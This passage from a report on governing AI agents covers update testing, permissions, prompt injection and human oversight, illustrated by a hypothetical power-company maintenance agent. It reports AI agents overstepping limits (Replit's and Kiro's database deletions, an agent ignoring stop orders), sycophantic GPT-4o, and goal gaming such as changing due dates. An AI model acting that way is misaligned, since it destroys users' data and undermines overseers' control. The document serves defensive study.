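On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Over the weekend, users began complaining that it praised them too much. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, and by late the next day every user was back on an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

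OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company said such behaviour could be a safety concern, for instance for users' mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had meant to make the model feel more intuitive. Its first explanation, quoted by Engadget, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If a developer tests an update by releasing it to a few users for a few days and counting how many like the answers, an update that flatters them may well pass. The maintenance agent could go wrong in a similar way if its developer trained it on planners' ratings, because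 planners might give high marks to an agent that agrees a repair can wait.

OpenAI had to reverse a different kind of change that August, when it released GPT-5 and cut off access to earlier models. Some users found the new model colder, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o. The Daily Dot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said suddenly removing the old models had been a mistake. People had come to rely on how the old model behaved, so replacing it could cause problems even if GPT-5 wasn't faulty.

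### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to review some updates before they exist. A manufacturer that applies to sell an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
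- how it will develop, test and introduce them;
- what effect they are likely to have, including any new risks.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without a new application for each one. Some other modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain the program for two more makes of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in 1,000 scans that specialists have already labelled. The plan wouldn't cover changing the program to look for tumours too.

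The FDA issued this guidance in August 2025 and still listed it as final in February 2026. It applies to all three main routes by which devices reach the American market.

### Banks: testing models throughout their use

American bank regulators have published guidance on testing models since 2011, mainly for statistical models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default. Three federal agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to validate a model before its first use, compare its outputs with what later happens, and keep checking whether changes in customers, products or markets have made it less accurate. The people who challenge a model need enough expertise and independence to find its faults, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

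Under the guidance, a bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider further analysis and review its existing controls. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their existing practices. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

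Despite the exclusion, bank examiners were using existing frameworks, including model-risk management, to assess banks' AI, according to unnamed sources cited in June 2026 in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would formally ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future".

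On November 4, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that does cover these systems. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that under the framework, testing a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary, or if updates, prompts or a supplier's changes alter its behaviour. Steptoe adds that giving an agent more authority or access can materially change its risk even if the model stays the same. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (the administration's term for AI) reports that the framework also encourages testing whether a system responds differently to similar prompts. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks. State regulators published their own optional framework for examiners in September.

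| | FDA change plans | Federal bank guidance of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | AI-enabled medical devices | Statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic |
| **Who decides whether an update is acceptable** | FDA approves the plan; manufacturer tests each update against it | Bank |
| **New use** | May need a new application | Bank considers further analysis |
| **Legal force** | Guidance is advisory, but the device needs FDA authorisation | Advisory |
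| **Evidence after release** | Depends on the plan and the device | Compare outputs with real outcomes |

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Both regimes assume that somebody can say what a model is for. The manufacturer of the stroke program can list its likely updates and collect labelled scans to test them. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower has defaulted. People use a general-purpose model, however, for thousands of purposes, often without a known right answer, and its developer can't reliably predict what further training will change. A plan for the GPT-4o update might have listed a more intuitive model as its goal, but testing under that plan would have caught the flattery only if somebody had thought to include a test for it.

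Deployers are in a better position to borrow these ideas, because they use the model for something narrower. Nobody could write a useful change plan for everything GPT-6 Astra does, but the power company could write one for planning repairs:

| Change | Check before full use |
|---|---|
| **New wording in the instructions** | Run the regression tests, several times per case |
| **New model version** | Run the regression tests, compare both versions on 30,000 calls, then give the new one 5% of jobs for 30 days |
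| **New tool or higher spending limit** | Review by staff outside the maintenance department, then a trial on a few jobs |
| **New task, such as storm repairs** | Treat the agent as a new system |
| **Urgent security fix** | Install it at once, but let the agent only draft work orders until the tests are finished |

The company should set the pass marks before it sees the results, as a manufacturer does in an FDA plan. Otherwise, a manager who wants the new version will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The company should also record what happened to the equipment afterwards, because that is the closest thing it has to a bank's record of defaults.

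Such a plan works only if the company knows a change is coming. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that suppliers may alter the underlying model without any matching change in the customer's contract. The OCC encourages banks to consider whether suppliers must give advance notice of material changes. Even with notice, the power company can't finish a 30-day trial of the new version if the developer retires the old one two weeks later.

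## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Some harmful tool calls will get through however carefully the power company re-tests its maintenance agent. The damage they do depends largely on what the agent can reach. For example, if the agent can draft purchase orders but not place them, a bad order is more likely to waste a buyer's time than the company's money.

### Instructions and enforced limits

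If an agent is limited to $5,000 per order only by an instruction, the model receives that limit as text, along with suppliers' emails, the stock list and everything else it reads, and all of this text can affect its next action. The model would usually comply, but it might misread a price or give more weight to an email that calls a part urgent than to the limit, and nothing else would stop the order.

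If the purchasing system itself rejects the agent's orders above $5,000, ordinary code checks each order after the model has made its decision. The code only compares two numbers, so the result is the same whichever model version is running and whatever the emails said. The company can test the limit a few times, instead of running 30,000 clean trials, and keep relying on it when the model changes.

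In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin reported on social media that he had told the agent to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable. He said Replit was separating development databases from live ones. This remedy limits what the agent can reach, whereas Lemkin had relied on the agent following an instruction.

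An agent can exceed its role without any attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a company's test of an assistant built to file requests for data access. When a tester mentioned a deadline, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance warns that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective.

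Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal recommended placing controls outside both the model and the agent. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," he told a conference in October (MeriTalk, 2026). His company sells security products, so he has an interest in saying this, but the Replit case supports his recommendation.

Enforced limits cover only what someone thought to write a rule about. A $5,000 spending limit doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong bearing for $4,000.

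### One tool call, five checks

Suppose the agent orders a $1,800 cooling fan for transformer 41. The request can go through five checks before the supplier receives it.

1. The purchasing system establishes who is asking. The agent presents a credential, such as a digital key or token, that belongs to it alone.
2. A separate program looks up whether this agent may create orders. Under least privilege, which means giving a user or agent only the access that its task needs, it may order parts but not add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details.
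3. The network checks the destination against an allow list, which names every address the agent may contact, and blocks all others. The purchasing system is on the list.
4. A counter checks the price against the limit for one order, and the day's total against a daily limit.
5. The purchasing system applies its own rules. It might reject a fan that doesn't fit transformer 41, or a second order for a fan already on its way.

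The system has to check an agent's permissions on every call. The agencies warn that if it checks them only when it starts, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. If the company withdrew the agent's right to order parts at noon, for example, an agent relying on that morning's approval could keep ordering them.

An agent that places orders needs a limit on its total spending as well as on the size of each order. A faulty agent that placed one $5,000 order a second would commit $300,000 in a minute. A daily limit of $20,000 would hold it to that amount until the next day, even if nobody was watching. The agencies also recommend limiting how fast an agent uses resources, which can interrupt a runaway task.

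Isolation limits how far a fault can spread by running the agent in an environment cut off from systems it doesn't need. An attacker who took control of an isolated maintenance agent's computer would have no route from there to the payroll system.

When the agent closed the work order for transformer 41 instead of 14, its action would have passed the first four checks, because closing work orders is part of its job. Only the fifth could catch the mistake. The maintenance database could refuse to close an order without a technician's report on the same transformer. Enforcing this rule in the database would prevent the mistake, while using it as an alert would only notify someone afterwards.

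### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it an employee's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, says this has rapidly become common. The agent can reach everything the employee can, and the logs don't distinguish its actions from the employee's. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at the October conference that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges.

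In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests a rule for choosing an agent's identity. An agent doing a job for the business should have its own identity, with permissions for that job. An agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person have permission to do, and the logs record both identities.

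The maintenance agent works for the business when it plans the week's repairs. But if a planner asks it to move a visit to a site she has no authority over, the scheduling system should reject the change. Otherwise she could use the agent to make changes she isn't allowed to make herself.

Thakker also recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. An agent that manages computer systems could prepare a change, which would then go through the same review as a human engineer's.

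#### Credentials that expire

Many companies give an agent an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to use a service. NIST points out that the key doesn't prove identity, because anybody who obtains it can use it. Keys often give broad access, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. If the credential expires after 15 minutes, the thief has at most 15 minutes, whereas a key that the company changes once a year could remain useful for months. Tying the credential to the computer that requested it also helps, since a copy won't work elsewhere. But some systems also store a refresh token, which they use to get new credentials when the old ones expire. Thakker warns that a refresh token kept beside the agent is itself a long-lived secret.

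A proxy, which is a program between the agent and the purchasing system, can attach the credential to the agent's requests so that the agent doesn't have to hold it. This makes the credential harder to steal, but if the proxy attaches it to any request, an agent under an attacker's influence can still misuse it. The proxy therefore needs its own list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each agent.

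The six agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges. If each agent has its own identity, the company can cut it off in an emergency without locking out the staff.

#### The state of the standards

Some of the necessary standards already exist. OAuth 2.0 lets one program give another limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives programs identities that other programs can check. A newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, lets programs describe permissions as narrow as viewing a single record. Standards bodies are still working on others, including Transaction Tokens, which is meant to help ensure that authority narrows as one agent delegates work to the next.

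The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the technology that agents rely on for identity and access "is still maturing in its use and deployment". Identifying agents and controlling their access is harder when members of the public use their own agents. A shop or bank has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

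NIST began a programme on agent standards in February 2026, with security and identity among its priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In a concept paper that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cyber-security centre, the NCCoE, asked basic questions, including whether information about an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task.

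The paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape ten principles that NIST published on October 27 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent should have an identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

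NIST (2026) finished one part of this work in September, when it issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens. The planned practice guide for agents, with worked examples, is still to come. In November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". A power company can already require a supplier to support OAuth 2.0 and short-lived credentials, but it can't yet ask for an agent built to a finished NIST guide.

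### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model acts on them as if they came from its user. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text, and does not reliably keep them apart. An email that appears to come from a supplier might discuss a late delivery and also contain an instruction to order 50 bearings. The planted instruction could also be on a website or in the reply to a tool call.

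The six agencies recommend filtering what an agent reads, but say that controls on inputs only partly reduce such risks. A company should therefore assume that some injected instructions will get through, and limit what they can make the agent do.

Prompt injection is one way to create a confused deputy, a program with real authority that somebody with less authority manipulates into using it on their behalf. The agencies illustrate the problem with an invented procurement agent:

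1. An organisation wants an agent to handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start.
2. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.
3. An attacker takes control of a minor tool that the agent uses, and sends it carefully worded requests.
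4. The agent carries out the requests with its own privileges. It alters contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do.
5. The logs record a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery.

The tool was low-risk by itself but became dangerous because it was connected to a powerful agent. If the organisation had given the agent read-only access to contracts, the attack could not have altered them. A limit on payments would have reduced the loss, and a permission check on each request would have given the organisation another chance to refuse it.

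Biometric Update reports that, in NIST's framework, stopping a confused deputy requires combining several measures, including least privilege and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules, whereas a second language model judging whether the request looks reasonable might not.

The power company could also divide the work between two agents. The first would read suppliers' emails but could not place orders. The second would place orders but never see the emails. The first would send the second only a part number, a price and a delivery date, each in a fixed field. An instruction hidden in an email would not fit any of these fields, so it would not reach the second agent. A false price would still get through, so the purchasing system should check the price against the contract.

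### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups. The examples in the table apply them to the maintenance agent.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Privilege** | The agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its identity | An attacker orders parts through the agent's account |
| **Design and configuration** | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | The agent can still edit turbine records after that project has ended |
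| **Behaviour** | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or somebody manipulates it | Told to reduce overdue repairs, the agent changes their due dates |
| **Structural** | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | The agent and a scheduling agent keep revising each other's plans until the database slows down |
| **Accountability** | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Three agents handled an order, and no log explains why the part is wrong |

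Tight permissions help most with the first group. They also limit the damage from the behavioural risks, but they can't make the agent interpret its goal correctly.

CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, acknowledged when it announced the guidance on May 1 that organisations already use agents in mission-critical environments, despite the agencies' advice to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. It also advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand an agent's access gradually, and to require human approval for high-impact actions, though an agent that did only low-risk work would hardly need such approval.

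One way to reconcile the two is to treat risk as depending on both the task and the agent's permissions. Planning next week's repairs is fairly low-risk if the agent drafts a schedule that a planner corrects, but riskier if the agent's schedule sends crews out automatically. The agencies suggest judging actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily they can be reversed, which leaves each organisation to decide where low risk ends. A company under pressure to show savings from its agent may class too many actions as low-risk.

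### Agents and physical equipment

Guidance on operational technology from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The models can produce plausible but false information, and may give different answers when given the same readings. Engineers also struggle to establish why a model made a particular decision, which makes it harder to correct faults and satisfy safety rules.

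Speed is another problem. The equipment that protects a power line has to disconnect it within a fraction of a second of a fault, but a general-purpose model may take several seconds to write an answer.

The nine agencies place different kinds of AI at different levels of an industrial system. Predictive models, which learn to forecast quantities such as a bearing's remaining life, typically work close to the equipment. Language models typically belong in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the control network, as the maintenance agent does.

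#### Data that flows one way

The agencies prefer that the control network push data out and that the AI system have no standing connection back in. At the power company, the control network would send temperature readings every minute to an intermediate server, where the agent would read them. The agent could not request a reading from the control network, and an attacker who took over the agent could not use it to reach the circuit breakers.

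Some companies use hardware called a data diode to let data flow only out of the control network. It has a transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the other, so no software error can send a command back through it. This also prevents the agent from asking for a missing reading or checking a strange one.

A one-way link also doesn't stop an agent from acting through people. The agent's work orders go to crews, who have full access to the equipment.

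In an example the agencies invented, which is close to the maintenance agent, an AI system predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The targets are to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only operational risk the agencies list is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure seems at least as serious, and a company copying the example should add that risk. The guidance does say elsewhere that overreliance on AI can lead staff to miss safety information that the AI has missed.

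It also recommends failsafe mechanisms that return AI-enabled processes to ordinary automation or manual control. These mechanisms work only if staff can still do the job, and the agencies warn that staff may lose those skills.

#### Physical interlocks

An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action until a set condition is met. In one common design, the key to a high-voltage enclosure stays trapped in the power switch until somebody turns the switch off. If an AI maintenance agent wrongly recorded that a unit was disconnected, a technician who believed the record still could not open the enclosure while the unit was live.

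The interlock protects the technician because it is independent of the agent. It has no network connection, and it responds to the position of the switch rather than to an entry in a database. An electronic lock that relied on the maintenance records would be much weaker, since the agent's false entry could unlock the door.

Interlocks prevent only the specific dangers their designers had in mind. The trapped key doesn't protect a crew working on an overhead line, and it doesn't ensure that anyone repairs a transformer the agent has marked as finished.

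### Two permission sets for the maintenance agent

The table compares overly broad permissions with adequate ones. The access described at the start falls between the two, because the agent works from copied sensor data but can use work orders and purchasing freely.

| | Too broad | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The maintenance manager's login | The agent's own identity, with credentials that last 15 minutes |
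| **Sensor data** | Direct connection to the control network | One-way copy |
| **Work orders** | Create, change, close and delete any order | Create and change orders; close one only if a technician has reported on the same equipment |
| **Parts** | Any order from any supplier | Approved suppliers, up to $5,000 an order and $20,000 a day |
| **Crews** | Send any crew anywhere | Draft the schedule, which a planner releases |
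| **Safety status of equipment** | Can mark equipment as disconnected | Read only |
| **Email** | Read and send from the department's mailbox | Read messages about repairs and parts; write only to approved addresses |
| **Logs and permissions** | Can change both | No access |

The company can easily create the broad set of permissions by copying the manager's account, but the adequate set requires work in at least four systems. Some older maintenance software may not support such narrow permissions. The company could then put a program in front of it that checks each request.

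The adequate set would still allow plenty of mistakes. The agent could order a $4,000 part nobody needs, or put an urgent repair at the bottom of the list. The rule on closing work orders would fail if the technician typed the wrong number in her report. But the agent could no longer delete the maintenance history, put a false safety status in the records or spend a month's budget overnight.

The agent may also have more access than the table shows. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials or exploit a weakness to gain more. If a contractor once left the manager's password in a folder the agent can read, the agent effectively has the broad set.

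### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had been involved in at least two outages at AWS, its cloud business. The newspaper said one interruption, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours. TechTarget quotes one of the employees as saying that Kiro, a coding agent, had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes another, who said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

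Amazon rejected much of this. It said there had been one interruption, in one of its 39 regions, to a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false" and said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or without one. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

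AWS has not published its internal report, so outsiders can't determine how many outages there were. The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts differ less on permissions than they seem to. According to the newspaper, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had an operator's permissions and nobody was required to review their changes. Amazon says it has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

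Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption, but an experienced engineer may go years with permission to delete a live system and never think of doing so to solve a small problem. A company that lets an agent work under the engineer's role is relying on the agent to show the same judgement. A separate identity for the agent would have let Amazon give the engineer permission to delete the system without giving it to Kiro.

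Commercial pressure may work against such care. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely.

### What tight limits cost

Limits also block useful work. An agent that can contact only approved suppliers can't buy a part that only an unapproved company has in stock, and a 15-minute credential may expire halfway through a long task. Somebody also has to keep the allow lists up to date. NIST adds that if an agent keeps asking people for access, they may start to approve its requests without reading them.

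Neither NIST's post nor the six agencies' guidance quantifies the loss. The agencies say that until standards mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. This gives the power company a general priority, but doesn't help it much in choosing between a $5,000 limit and a $10,000 one.

The company could measure how much staff time the limits would take by running the adequate permission set for 30 days in a mode that records the calls it would refuse but lets them through, while still blocking the most dangerous actions. Suppose it would refuse 100 of the 20,000 daily calls, and one of those 100 is harmful. If staff need three minutes to deal with each refusal, enforcing the limits would take five hours of work a day and prevent one of the agent's two harmful calls.

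Five hours a day is worth spending to prevent a missed repair on a transformer but not to prevent a duplicate email, so the company should look at each rule separately. If 60 of the refusals come from three regular suppliers missing from the allow list, adding those suppliers would save three hours a day at little risk. The company should also count how many repairs crews complete, because an agent may abandon a whole job after one refusal, and a count of refused calls would record only the refusal.

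## Human approval and supervision

Even with the narrower permissions, the maintenance agent could order a $4,000 part that nobody needs. A person could refuse the order before it goes out, stop the agent partway through the job, or find the order in the records the next morning. People call all three "keeping a human in the loop", but the person's task is different in each.

| | Approval before each action | Supervision with power to interrupt | Review afterwards |
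|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person must know** | What this call will change, and whether the job needs it | What the agent is trying to do, and what normal work looks like | What happened, and what should have happened |
| **Time available** | As long as the agent can wait | Seconds or minutes | Hours or weeks |
| **What the person can change** | Refuse the call, or in some systems edit it | Stop the rest of the job | Correct what is still correctable, and change the agent's permissions or instructions |

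Approval gives a person the most control, but software separate from the agent has to block each action until the person answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop.

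A supervisor has less time because the maintenance agent makes a call about every four seconds. In the minute a supervisor needs to understand one call, the agent makes about 14 more. Someone who reviews the work the next day can take longer and may be able to cancel the order, but can't undo a fire in transformer 41.

### How many people approval takes

If a person spends one minute reviewing each of the agent's 20,000 daily calls, the reviews take 333 hours a day, which is the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends too, the company would need to employ nearly 60 full-time reviewers. The reviews would also slow the agent down. If it makes its calls one after another and waits a minute for each approval, it can make at most 1,440 a day.

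The company could ask people to approve only the calls that are hard to reverse, such as orders to suppliers. If these make up 1% of the total, there are 200 a day, and reviewing them at three minutes each takes 10 hours. The 1% is assumed but plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Almost half of those calls were for software engineering, so a power company's share might differ.

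The other 19,800 calls would go ahead without approval. If harmful calls are equally common in both groups, reviewers would see one every 50 days, and 99% of harmful calls would go ahead unreviewed. If half of the harmful calls are among the hard-to-reverse calls that need approval, reviewers who made no mistakes would stop one harmful call a day, and another would go ahead unreviewed.

Human approval would probably miss the mix-up over transformer 41. The company would class closing a work order as reversible because anyone can reopen it with a click, but the transformer may burn out before anyone does. If the agent closes 1,000 work orders a day, adding closures to the list of actions that need approval would take another 50 hours of review a day. The database rule that requires a technician's report on the same transformer takes much less time.

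Small changes can also add up. Postponing an inspection by a week is easy to reverse, but if the agent does it every week, nobody ever inspects the transformer.

An approval system also needs a way to sort tool calls. Yan used a language model to classify tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting files. In a simulation, this approach failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, though the test included difficult cases by design.

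### How often people approve requests or stop checking

When Anthropic studied real-world use of its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked users by default to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

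Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to active supervision. That may be partly right, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Among customers' own agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

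Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many users had largely stopped checking. Users approved 97% of permission requests, though this doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

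*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python" without asking for approval. A Python program can do almost anything, so this comes close to approving everything in advance.

Some of these habits have contributed to failures in live systems. In May 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses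 in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it.

### Whether people catch mistakes

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

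The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the power company's planners would. Anthropic was also about to make the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. But the gap is so wide that neither fact is likely to explain all of it.

Yan's experiment had better results for human approval. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. When a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones, people blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask for permission, and when it did, they approved two-thirds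 of the overreaching actions.

The experiments may have produced different results partly because bad actions were far more common in Yan's study. More than a third of the actions there were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The maintenance agent, with one harmful call in 10,000, is much closer to Anthropic's test.

Both results fit older research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A planner who approves the wrong bearing makes an error of commission. If the agent omits an urgent inspection, approval can't help because there is no action to approve.

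Human reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People who had to correct each figure they rejected rejected fewer figures overall, including fewer correct ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

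Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect in pathology. Experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. The AI's advice also led experts to correct their own mistakes 29 times.

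*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. A planner who is accountable for a failed transformer may therefore be less prone to automation bias than a paid tester, though nobody has measured this for an agent like the maintenance agent.

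The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. It assumes that the agent makes two harmful calls a day, that one of them is among the 200 calls that people approve, and that reviewing those 200 takes 10 hours.

| Share of harmful calls reviewers catch | Harmful calls that still go ahead each year | Hours of review for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 365 | 10 |
| 60% | 511 | 17 |
| 13.6% | 680 | 74 |
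| 5% | 712 | 200 |

### The officials' disagreement of October 2026

Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security lead who wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, told the same October conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reported that cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it. Rojas would let agents do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, good risk management and continuous monitoring. According to MeriTalk, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said by contrast that "[the] human has always to be in the loop."

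Rojas is right that an agency can't have people approve every action of a busy agent. The staffing calculation shows the cost, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that reviewers would miss most of the harmful actions. But a shortage of staff is also a reason to give agents less to do. His alternative needs people too. The power company's monitor produced enough alerts to occupy one reviewer all day, and nearly all of them were false. Kevin Walsh of GAO told the conference that the government doesn't have enough oversight of the technology or enough ability to understand what it is doing. An agency that can't staff approvals may also lack the people to read reports.

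Whether Phogat is right depends on what the human does. If he meant that a person should approve every action, the evidence is against him. A more practical version would give each agent a named person who understands its work and can stop it, which is close to what EU law will require for high-risk systems. Phogat also argued that people remain responsible for the consequences of using AI, just as an adult who gives a child a gun remains responsible for what happens. That argument holds regardless of how many mistakes people catch. But if the power company made a planner responsible for 20,000 calls a day that she had no time to read, it could blame her for mistakes without having made the agent any safer.

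US Army Cyber Command takes an approach between the two. Its head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that people were overseeing all of its agents' work while a board decided which tasks the agents could do alone (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Deciding task by task makes sense, but the board needs to know how often its supervisors notice harmful calls. If they notice only 13.6% of them, finding none in 30,000 calls rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,400.

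### Making review more effective

The simplest improvement is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending them more actions to review can make the system less safe. This result comes from a calculation, not a study of people, but it is consistent with the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment.

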